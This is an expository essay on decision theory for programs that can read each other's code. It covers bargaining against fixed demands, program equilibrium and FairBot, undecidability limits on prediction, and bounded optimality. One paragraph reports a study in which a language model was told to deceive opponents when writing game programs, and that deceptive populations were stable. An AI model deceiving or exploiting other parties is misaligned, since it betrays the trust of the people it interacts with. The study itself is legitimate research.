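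For modal decision theories this can't be right, because LaVictoire's argument still works with a small change. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove both that the agent goes left and that it goes right, so both universes would give the good outcome. A theory whose only information about its universe is what is provable about the outcome would therefore act the same way in both. If the theory won in both, PA+100 would prove that the theory acts differently in them, and so would prove its own consistency. The same argument works for any number in place of 100, so raising M doesn't help.

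Adding more consistency axioms would not be enough to make a predictor that is always right about modal UDT. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests using PA together with every true statement of the form "no number has property X", where a program can check whether any given number has the property. This would be enough because what modal UDT does depends only on which of its proof searches succeed, and a search fails when no number encodes the proof it is looking for. But no program can list all the true statements of this form, so this predictor could not be a program.

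## Dividing ten dollars with an opponent who reads the code

The predictors so far had nothing to gain from the programs they defeated, but more often, someone who reads another player's code wants something from that player. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a small bargaining game to argue that even against opponents with something to gain, every program does worse than some other program in some situation. LDT stands for logical decision theory, the family that includes functional and updateless decision theory.

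In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $10, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the post's symmetrical version, each player asks for a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the two requests total $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The players may read each other's code before making their requests.

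### A fixed demand for nine dollars

The program "return 9" asks for $9 whoever it is playing. The post compares it to a rock with "$9" painted on it. Its opponent does best by asking for $1.

Let X be any program, and suppose first that X always asks for $1 when it meets "return 9". Then "return 9" gets $9 against X. X averages at most $5 against a copy of itself, because two copies in the same position have the same average and can't share more than $10. So "return 9" does better against X than X does.

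Now suppose that X sometimes returns more than 1 against "return 9", and that "return 9" is the opponent this time. Whenever X returns more than 1, the two demands total more than $10 and X gets nothing, so X averages less than $1. The program "return 1" always gets $1 against this opponent, so it outperforms X.

One of these cases must hold, so no program is dominant if the environments include the game against "return 9" and, for every program, the game against a copy of that program. In the ten-box problem, the target's own probabilities made its loss unavoidable. X has more freedom here, because it can do as well as possible against "return 9" by giving in. But giving in is also what makes "return 9" so successful against X.

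A commenter objected that a rational player needs to do as well as anyone else could in its position, not as well as its opponent, and that "return 9" gets nothing when it plays against itself. Both points are true, but the proof already compares programs in the same position. In the first case, "return 9" does better against X than X does against itself.

Another commenter said that a rock has no preferences, so it gains nothing by winning. The commenter added that if someone put the rock there to get the money, that person is the real opponent. The objection doesn't affect the comparison of payoffs, since whoever installed "return 9" collects the $9. But it suggests that X's response should depend on where a demand comes from.

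### Does it matter who made the demand?

The post's logical agent gives in to a rock that just happens to have "$9" on it, but not to a player who notices how well rocks do and turns itself into one, or builds a robot that always asks for $9. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, argues for treating them differently because if an agent accepted unfair splits from simple programs, anyone about to play against it could gain by becoming a simple program. It would still be silly to refuse grain from a field because it yields an "unfair" amount.

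One commenter on the post therefore put the game outside the class of fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what an agent does, not on its algorithm. X might let one program have $9 and leave another with nothing, even though both asked for the same sum. The post's author replied that if playing against a logical agent is unfair, logical agents don't belong in a class of fair agents either, so it makes no sense to call them the best in fair problems.

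The complaint applies to only some versions of X. If X responds only to how much its opponent will ask for, any two programs that ask for $9 get the same result against it. The game against X is then fair, and an X that gives in still loses to "return 9". If X also responds to its opponent's code or history, the game may be unfair, but the unfairness comes from X. The game against "return 9" is fair in any case, because that program ignores its opponent.

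The proof also works if X has the history of each demand. Two copies of "return 9" can have identical text, so X would need separate information about who wrote each one and why. Suppose X has that information and returns 1 against accidental demands but not against deliberate ones. We can then repeat the proof with a deliberate demand in both cases. If X always returns 1 against it, the deliberate demand outperforms X in the game against X. If X sometimes returns something else, "return 1" outperforms X in the game against the deliberate demand.

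### Yielding some of the time

X can also give in at random. Let p be the probability that X asks for $1 when it plays against "return 9". The rest of the time, X asks for more and neither player gets anything. "Return 9" then averages $9 × p. If p is less than 5/9, this average is less than $5, and the owner of "return 9" would have done better to ask for an even split.

Yudkowsky suggests a rule of this kind for the ordinary ultimatum game. A player who thinks $5 is fair accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the proposer's average payoff falls a little as the offer gets lower. Offering $4 brings the proposer about $4.99 on average, and offering $1 brings about $4.97. The rule sometimes accepts low offers because otherwise two players who disagreed slightly about what was fair,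 say $5 and $4.99, would get nothing.

In the symmetrical game, suppose X asks for $5 when it meets its own copy. Three values of p give these averages:

| Probability that X yields | X gets from "return 9" | "Return 9" gets from X |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 55% | $0.55 | $4.95 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 |

At 55%, the first half of the proof no longer works. "Return 9" gets an average of $4.95 from X, while X gets $5 from its own copy. If X treats demands of $6, $7 and $8 in the same way, no fixed demand gets more than $5 from it.

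But the second half of the argument still applies in full, because X averages only 55 cents against "return 9", while "return 1" gets a dollar. The post's author gave this answer to a commenter who thought Yudkowsky's rule had already dealt with the argument. X can't escape both halves, because it would have to yield every time to escape the second and no more than five times in nine to escape the first.

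Yielding only 55% of the time may still be worthwhile, even though it loses an average of 45 cents against an opponent who always asks for $9. Suppose that a share s of opponents ask for $9 whatever X does. The others read X's code first, and ask for $9 if that would bring them more than $5, or for $5 otherwise. A program that always yields gets $1 from everyone. A program that yields 55% of the time averages $0.55 from the first group and gets $5 from the readers, for an overall average of 5 − 4.45s dollars. This is more than $1 unless about 90% or more of opponents always ask for $9. So the rule may be an excellent policy, depending on whom the program will meet, even though it isn't dominant.

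The commenter who called the game unfair also argued that anyone who chose "return 9" because it succeeds in this game would be making a deliberate demand, and would get slightly less than $5 from an agent that followed Yudkowsky's rule. This is a good reason not to install "return 9" if one expects such opponents, but it doesn't help X against a fixed demand that is already in place.

The rule also lacks a foundation. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a solution for two logical agents from any plausible formal theory. If each agent tries to act as it would have committed to act in advance, both may try to commit to demanding $9, and neither has an obvious way to commit first.

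### When it pays to be readable

The readers in that calculation ask for only $5 because they can see that X would resist a larger demand, so an agent can benefit from having an opponent who reads its code. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a causal agent accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. According to Yudkowsky, an updateless agent would get $9 from a causal proposer who can see that the agent rejects anything less.

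The same thing can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets −1.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets the players submit programs that can read each other's code. A *program equilibrium* is a choice of one program for each player such that no player could get more by replacing only their own. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other program betrays them and they get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

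Tennenholtz then proves a much more general theorem about the results players can bring about by each choosing an action, perhaps at random. Some program equilibrium produces each such result, provided it gives every player at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In this equilibrium, all the players submit the same text, which lists what each should do and how the others will punish anyone who submits something different.

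The theorem doesn't settle how to divide the $10. Either player can keep the other from getting anything by asking for $10, so by the theorem, every split that gives both players at least $1 is an equilibrium. That includes an even split, but also $9 for one player and $1 for the other. A program in equilibrium also needs to be a best reply only to the programs that the other players submitted, whereas a dominant program must be a best reply to every program they could submit.

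Tennenholtz's equilibria are also very brittle, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). An extra space in one program is enough to end the cooperation. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note that two earlier researchers, Howard and McAfee, had each invented the same program. Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee as a formula of mathematical logic, so their programs would have defected against each other.

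A more tolerant program could run its opponent to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. Each simulation has some chance of being the last, so the chain eventually ends. When two of these programs meet, the last simulated program cooperates and all the others copy it.

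### How two FairBots come to cooperate

FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate too. Provided that PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it. It is less obvious why two FairBots cooperate with each other, because it looks consistent for both to find a proof and cooperate, but also for neither to find one and both to betray.

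Löb's theorem rules out the second. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The proof has four steps:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and the second if it finds a proof of A. PA can verify both facts from the code, so it proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Any proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
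3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a statement of this form only if it proves the sentence itself. So PA proves "A and B".
4. Both FairBots' searches succeed, and both cooperate.

The argument never assumes that the two programs have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when betrayal would get it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent also passes a second test, in which PA+1 must prove that the opponent betrays DefectBot, which always betrays. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot betrays it. FairBot passes, so it and PrudentBot cooperate.

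The second test uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after failing to find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that this search fails requires the assumption that PA is consistent, which PA+1 adds.

### Why PrudentBot is not the best program either

For any program X, there is an opponent that betrays X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 0 from it, while any other program gets at least 2. Barasz and colleagues use this example to show that no program does best against every opponent. The example is as crude as the problem that withheld the million from anyone following timeless decision theory, and one can dismiss it as unfair for the same reason.

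They also looked for a best program for this game among *modal agents*, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot that act only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour. One obstacle was TrollBot, which judges its opponents by how they would treat DefectBot. The other obstacles don't involve punishing a program for what it does in a different game.

One obstacle is JustBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates *with FairBot*. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everyone else gets 3 from JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot provably behaves like FairBot, and modal agents must treat the two alike. So any modal agent that cooperates with FairBot gets only 2 from JustBot.

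Another is a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Each is like FairBot but also requires that PA+K be consistent before it cooperates. PA+K is consistent but can't prove it, so an opponent needs stronger axioms to prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate. Every modal agent that betrays DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. CooperateBot cooperates without needing a proof, so it gets 2 from WaitFairBot at every K. But it also cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, and no modal agent can avoid that loss and still get the 2 points from WaitFairBot at every K.

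Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents it is likely to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They leave open whether modal agents have any natural and useful standard of optimality. They also note that using programs like FairBot turns other games into coordination or bargaining problems but doesn't show how to solve them. Even if two programs can prove things about each other, that may not settle which one gets the $9.

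### Matches between programs

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when eight programs that can read one another play the prisoner's dilemma in every pairing. They used the payoffs given above and checked the results by computer. Their DupocBot is a FairBot with a limit on proof length. TitForTatBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. OBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. These are the payoffs of five of the programs against one another, with each program's total against all eight, including its own copy:

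| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | OBot | DupocBot | Total against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 13 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

No program on the list has the highest payoff in every column. Adding more programs wouldn't help, because no deterministic program can do best against both OBot and DefectBot. OBot betrays any program that betrays DefectBot, so a program can get more than 0 from OBot only by cooperating with DefectBot, which loses it a point.

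DupocBot has the highest total, but the total gives every opponent equal weight. Two of DupocBot's results depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues assume that those proofs are too long for DupocBot to find. If DupocBot can find them, it gets 2 instead of 3 in each of those matches, and its total falls to 13, level with TitForTatBot.

DupocBot gets 3 from one of the remaining programs, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will betray it. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "betray" are swapped throughout. Since the proof system treats the two words symmetrically, the programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it, so it must be the one that betrays.

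Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population started as a random mixture of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived alone in some populations and alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in most. These three programs each get a payoff of 2 against one another, so none has an advantage once the other five are gone.

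In further simulations, each program received only a signal about which program it was facing. In one set, being readable helped programs only once their opponents could learn enough. These programs cooperated if they assigned at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual betrayal. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

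Language models can now write the competing programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) told the model Kimi K2 either to maximize its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive where that would help. Each match had ten rounds. In every round, both players saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one. The two new programs then played a game while reading each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times and used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population would change.

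In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's coins, the plain payoff maximizers took over the whole population. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of only the cooperative type was stable, and so was one of only the deceptive type. These results are averages for three instructions to one model, so they are weak evidence about the best fixed program. But even among these three types, which did best depended on the game and the opponents.

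## Computable players and questions no program can answer

Most of the programs discussed so far lost because someone had read, run or reasoned about their code. But a program can also fail when nobody has looked at its code, because some questions have right answers that no program can always find.

The best known is the halting problem. Suppose an agent receives the text of a program and must say whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. A right answer earns $1, and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing. One of the two answers is always right, so an agent that always took the better action would be right about every program. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, no program can do this. For suppose that a program H could. Then one could write another program, D:

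```
def D():
    if H(text_of_D) == "halts":
        while True: pass      # run forever
    return                    # stop
```

D can contain its own text by a standard trick. D runs forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. If H never answers, it doesn't get the dollar. So if a rational agent is one that always takes the better of its options, no program is a rational agent.

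D resembles the ten-box problem, since a one-line program gives the right answer for D, and adding that answer to H only produces a new program with its own D. Unlike in the ten-box problem, nobody has to write D with H in mind, because a list of all programs in order of length already contains D and a similar program for every other candidate.

Some hard questions on the list don't involve a candidate. One is whether a program that searches the proofs of Peano arithmetic (PA) until it finds a contradiction ever stops. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, an agent that answers only when it has a proof in PA never gets the dollar for this question.

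### An opponent that never looks at the code

One objection is that no program could pay out these dollars. The paymaster can confirm the answer "halts" by running the program, but no finite run can confirm the answer "runs forever". Someone who counts only environments that are programs could dismiss the halting problem for this reason.

Nachbar and Zame proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) that a program can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that no program is a best response to it. The result also holds for many other games, provided that later rounds count for less than earlier ones. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) gives a similar result for players who care about their long-run average payoff. In that setting, a best response to the opponent exists, but no program can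 carry it out.

A simpler game based on a standard idea from computability theory shows how this can happen. Each program has a number (1, 2, 3 and so on). In round n, the player says 0 or 1. The opponent pays $½ for the first round, $¼ for the second, and so on, so the payments add up to $1 if they never stop. In round t, the opponent also runs each of the first t programs for t steps, with the program's own number as input. If the opponent ever finds that program n returned what the player said in round n, it stops paying for good.

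In every round n, the player has a safe answer, which is 1 if program n returns 0 for the input n, and 0 otherwise. But if the player is a program that uses no random numbers, its answer in round n depends only on n as long as the payments continue. Some program on the list, say number k, therefore computes the same answers. In round k, the player says exactly what program k returns for the input k. The opponent eventually finds this out, and the payments stop.

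Random numbers don't prevent this. If a randomising program were certain to keep its income forever, a program without random numbers could do so too, by working out in each round an answer that the randomising program might give and giving that answer.

Every program therefore averages less than $1. But a programmer who happens to know safe answers for enough rounds can write them into the code and get as close to $1 as they like. So for any program, another program earns more in the same environment. This means that even a single environment can have no best program, though being best in one environment is the weakest sense of "best" and the opponent here is an ordinary program that never looks at the player's code.

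### Economists' players as machines

Economists took up computability in a dispute about what rational players do. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore complained that one could easily name ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be right for some games. In the second part of the essay, from 1988, he explores what it takes to model "rational players" as computing machines. According to Barasz and colleagues, Binmore let the players exchange numbers encoding their programs before play, but still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

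Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, sets out the main results and credits many of the ideas to Binmore and Luca Anderlini. Each player's program receives the full text of the other player's program, which Binmore imagined each player having "written on his forehead". A program is rational in this setting if it always plays a best reply to the opponent's actual action.

The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and reply to the result, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. The rules must then say what happens when a program doesn't return an action. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, and admits that this is an arbitrary addition to the usual description of a game. The default can decide whether a rational program exists, as in this game, where player 1's payoff comes first:

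| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays b | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each player does best by matching the other. Suppose both defaults are b. Player 1 can then use a program that works out what player 2's program will do and copies it. If player 2's program never halts, player 1's doesn't either, so both play the default, b, and still match. More generally, if each player's default is a best reply to the other's, each player has a program that always makes a best reply.

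Now let player 1's default be a and player 2's be b. Player 2 can use a program that runs player 1's program and returns the opposite. If player 1's program never halts, player 2's doesn't either, so both players get their defaults, which don't match. No program for player 1 makes a best reply to this opponent.

This failure is weaker than it looks, because every program for player 1 gets 0 against that opponent. As with the ten boxes, the result changes if the opponent instead contains a copy of one fixed program and does the opposite of what the copy would do. The fixed program still gets 0, but either "always a" or "always b" gets 1 or 2.

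*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) also assumes that the players' algorithms are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Canning found that rational play is possible in a natural class of solvable games if the opponents also use rational algorithms. It is also possible for many other classes of games and opponents, but each class requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational in all of them. So a designer may be able to write a rational program if they know enough about the opponents, but not if the opponents are left unspecified.

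These results assume that players know a great deal, since they recognise each other's algorithms. In ordinary equilibrium theory, as Rubinstein notes, a player knows how the others behave, perhaps from having watched them for a long time. Rubinstein doubts that the lack of an always-rational program matters much to the study of limited rationality, and thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, size and observation. He may be right about people and firms, but the result still matters to anyone who wants to define a perfectly rational program, because it holds even without those limits.

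### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Forecasting has limits too, even though a forecaster only has to guess the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and the guess doesn't affect the sequence. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument, which builds a counterexample by reversing a method's own answers, against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal rule of inductive reasoning. In the version given by Sterkenburg (2026) in *Solomonoff induction*, Putnam required that the rule eventually detect every pattern a program can generate and that a program be able to carry out the rule, but no rule can meet both requirements.

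Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that for every program that predicts binary digits, another program generates a sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every step. The first digit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses before it has seen anything. Each later digit is the opposite of what it guesses after seeing all the previous digits.

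For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always repeat the previous digit. The sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a rival that guesses alternating digits, starting with 1, is always right. If the predictor uses random numbers, each digit of the sequence can be the one the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better in the long run than guessing by coin toss.

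Legg also works out how long a program must be to avoid such failures on simple sequences. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n digits long, however much time and data it has. A length only slightly greater than n is enough.

Legg's predictor of that length stores the number of programs of length n or less that produce digits forever. At each step, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until that many have produced enough digits, then predicts the next digit using one that matches the sequence so far. Without the stored number, it couldn't determine when to stop waiting for the remaining programs. No program can calculate this number for every n, because a predictor could then calculate it instead of storing it, and would be shorter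 than Legg's lower bound allows.

Leshem (2026) shows in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that a predictor can still do as well as every member of a large class, the *primitive recursive* programs. These programs set a limit on the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins, so they always halt. Leshem's predictor combines the forecasts of all such programs, gradually bringing in more of them and giving more weight to those that have done well. On every sequence, its average error exceeds that of any one of them by at most an amount that shrinks to zero.

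But Leshem's predictor isn't primitive recursive, and Leshem proves that no primitive recursive predictor could achieve this. On one computable sequence, every primitive recursive forecaster has a long-run average error of one half, while the average error of a suitable version of Leshem's predictor falls to zero. If we enlarge the class to all programs that always return a forecast, no program can match every member on every sequence. A program outside the primitive recursive class can match all of that class's members, but every program that always returns a forecast is already in the larger class.

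### An agent that expects to choose badly

The proofs about halting and forecasting don't apply to an agent with unlimited computing power, but a result in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) does. Hoang divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions. The first part follows the laws of probability exactly but isn't certain what the second will do, so it gives every option some positive probability. Without that uncertainty, the agent couldn't compare the options in Hoang's way, for the same reason that evidential reasoning can fail for deterministic programs.

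A decision is *counterfactually bad* if some other option has a higher expected reward under the agent's beliefs. Hoang proves in Theorem 1 that for any number n of options, there is a problem in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad decision.

The agent takes one of n closed boxes. It is certain that a predictor has the same data and knows the agent's prior. The predictor can therefore work out the probability the agent gives to taking each box. It puts the reward in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is at most 1/n. There is always such a box because the probabilities add up to 1.

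Suppose the agent believes it will take boxes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The limit is 25%, so the reward goes into box 3. The agent can work this out and knows that taking any other box would be a mistake, but it believes it will take one of them with probability 80%.

This is nearly the ten-box problem, but with the agent's beliefs about itself in place of the probabilities in a program's code. A target program in the ten-box problem actually loses at least nine times out of ten, whereas Hoang's theorem is about what the agent *expects*. The part that makes decisions might always take box 3, in which case the agent would win every time and its beliefs about itself would be badly wrong. But the agent can't correct those beliefs and go on winning with box 3. If it raised the probability of taking box 3 to 97% and gave 1% to each of the others, the reward would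 go into box 1.

If the agent's beliefs match how often it takes each box, it loses at least as often as the theorem's bound. The theorem assumes the agent is certain about the predictor, but Hoang notes that almost the same bound applies to an agent that is almost certain.

Hoang's problem requires the reward for an action to depend on how likely the agent thought it was to take that action. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, an idealised agent whose environment responds only to its actions. Hoang considers such an environment unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, where others can study it. Hoang concludes that every procedure one can write down sometimes fails to choose the counterfactually best option.

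### What more computing power would cure

A program can fail because it has too little computing power, or because the right action depends on its own output. The proofs about halting and forecasting seem to involve both, since they define the correct answer to be different from whatever the program returns. One way to separate the two causes is to give the agent more computing power without changing its environment.

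An agent with a halting oracle, the imaginary device that modal UDT needed for its proof searches, would get every dollar in the halting problem. D doesn't trap this agent, because D is an ordinary program and can't contain a working copy of the oracle. Ord and Kieu make this point about diagonal arguments in general in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*. A contradiction arises only if a machine of some type can compute the function built to differ from every function that machines of that type compute, and a more powerful machine can compute it without contradiction.

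The oracle also solves the repeated game, because in round n the agent can use it to check whether program n halts. In forecasting, the agent can follow the first program on the list that has produced all the digits so far and will produce another. It will then make only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a program generates. The failures at all three tasks therefore come from too little computing power, and none of them requires an environment that responds to what the agent's code would do.

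But an oracle helps only while the environment doesn't have one. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument still applies to predictors with a halting oracle if machines with the same oracle can generate the sequences, and that giving both sides a stronger oracle doesn't avoid the problem.

Players who read each other's code can face questions that no program can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) considers a game in which two players each call heads or tails, and one wins if the calls match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program, but in general it can't predict another player with the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* defines an oracle that answers some questions at random. Machines with this oracle can reason perfectly about environments that contain other machines with the same oracle. In this game, each player can then call heads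 with probability ½, and neither could gain by changing strategy.

In Hoang's problem and the ten-box problem, the agent fails only because the problem depends on the agent's own output or its beliefs about that output. Both proofs work however the agent arrives at its probabilities, with or without an oracle. Extra computational power could help only by making those probabilities too hard for the predictor to calculate. Hoang's theorem rules this out by assuming the agent is certain that the predictor can calculate them.

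## The best program under a given distribution of environments

No program does best in every environment, and against the opponent who stops paying, no program is best at all. A programmer who has to choose one can still ask which program earns the most on average, given how likely each environment is. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed this as the standard of rationality for programs. They argue that no program can meet the older standard, perfect rationality.

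### Functions and programs

Their definitions distinguish agent functions from agent programs. An *agent function* gives an action for every possible history of observations. It is a mathematical object, like an infinite table, and need not be computable. An *agent program* is code that a particular machine M runs one time step at a time. At each step, the program takes in an observation, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while it continues computing.

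Every program on M implements some agent function, but many agent functions cannot be implemented on M. These include some computable functions, because no program on M can return each of their actions by the time it is due.

An environment E has a starting state and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The designer's payoff depends on the whole history of states. Let V(f, E) be the payoff when function f acts in E, and let p(E) be the probability of E. The value of f is then an average over environments:

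V(f) = Σ p(E) × V(f, E)

A *perfectly rational* agent has the highest-value function of all. A *bounded-optimal* agent has the highest-value program that M can run, where a program's value is that of the function it implements.

Suppose a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory plays tournament chess against human grandmasters. The perfectly rational function makes the move with the best expected result at every moment, taking the clock into account. A program that finds the right move by searching the game to its end may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time and does not implement that function. But the memory has 67,108,864 bits, so at most 2^67,108,864 different programs could fit in it. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best average result and is therefore bounded-optimal, even though nobody knows which one.

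The best program depends on the machine as well as on p. In a smaller example, from Russell and Subramanian, three procedures for choosing an action take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent must act at a deadline that is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slowest procedure has a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so it averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes only 3.5 seconds and averages 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, and no other sequence does better.

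### Environments that read the program

Russell and Subramanian's environments respond only to actions, so two programs that do the same things at the same times always do equally well. A ten-box problem built against a fixed target is one of these environments, because the money is in the same box whichever program plays. In Newcomb's problem, however, the contents of the box depend on the player's program.

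To include environments that read the program's text, let V(l, E) be the average payoff from installing program l in environment E, where E may run l, prove theorems about it or rewrite it. If the machine can hold only programs up to some length, there are finitely many of them. If payoffs are also bounded, each program has an average payoff under the distribution p, and at least one program has the highest average, even when environments can read its text.

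*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) takes this idea furthest. In its definition, the environment stores the agent's program, runs it, and can change it. The designer chooses only the initial program, up to a maximum number of bits. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The designer fills in a small square of cells and earns a point for every step that a certain pattern inside it survives. Gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best agent is the initial square that keeps the pattern alive longest on average.

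Orseau and Ring compare agents only by their results, so whether the best agent reasons about itself depends on whether doing so improves those results. It may often need to reason about itself to do well. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

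The best program under p still loses the ten-box problem built against it at least nine times out of ten. If that problem has a probability of one in a billion and the prize is $1,000,000, losing costs the program at most a tenth of a cent on average. A rival that does better on this problem must lose at least as much in other environments, on average, as it gains here, because otherwise the first program would not be the best.

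The definition also covers an enemy who reads the designer's program and then writes a problem to defeat it. A universe containing such an enemy is one more environment, and the distribution p can give it a probability like any other. The definition does assume that p stays the same whichever program the designer picks.

The limit on program length is also necessary. Against the opponent who stops paying, a longer program can store more safe answers and earn more, so without a limit there is no best program. With a limit there is one, but raising the limit allows a better one. Orseau and Ring include a limit because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long.

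There may also be no best choice among idealised policies, which can use any probability. Imagine a predictor that pays an agent x dollars if it presses a button with probability x, but nothing if x is exactly 1. For every probability below 1, a slightly higher one pays more, so no policy is best. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a best policy always exists if the environment's response changes only gradually with the agent's probabilities. They think this is often realistic, since even a predictor with the source code may have to estimate the probabilities by running the program many times. Among programs of limited length, a best one exists even without this condition, because there are only finitely many of them.

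### Giving up $1,000 in one problem to win another

Under this definition, the best program may deliberately make what looks like the worse choice. An example can be built from bentarm's LessWrong post *How can we compare decision theories?* Any two decision theories that really differ must recommend different actions in some problem, which the post calls Scenario 1. Suppose one theory recommends A, which pays $1,000, and the other recommends B, which pays nothing.

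In Scenario 2, a predictor has already simulated the player in Scenario 1. The left envelope holds $1,000,000 if the simulated player chose B, and is empty otherwise. The right envelope always holds $1,000. The player knows all this and may take one envelope. A program that would choose A takes the right envelope, and a program that would choose B takes the left:

| Program's choice in Scenario 1 | Payoff in Scenario 1 | Payoff in Scenario 2 |
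|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Let q be the probability of Scenario 2, and 1 − q that of Scenario 1. The A program gets $1,000 whatever q is. The B program averages $1,000,000 × q, so it is better exactly when q is greater than 1/1000. If q is 1/500, for instance, it averages $2,000. Choosing between A and B at random doesn't help, because for either envelope the average payoff is linear in the probability of choosing B, so it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1.

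One commenter denied that this is a counterexample to any decision theory, arguing that the simulated player in Scenario 1 knows nothing about Scenario 2 and so loses through ignorance, not bad reasoning. That is a reasonable defence of a player who had no way of knowing. But a programmer who knows q can take it into account, and one who follows a theory that ignores q will choose the wrong program whenever q is above 1/1000.

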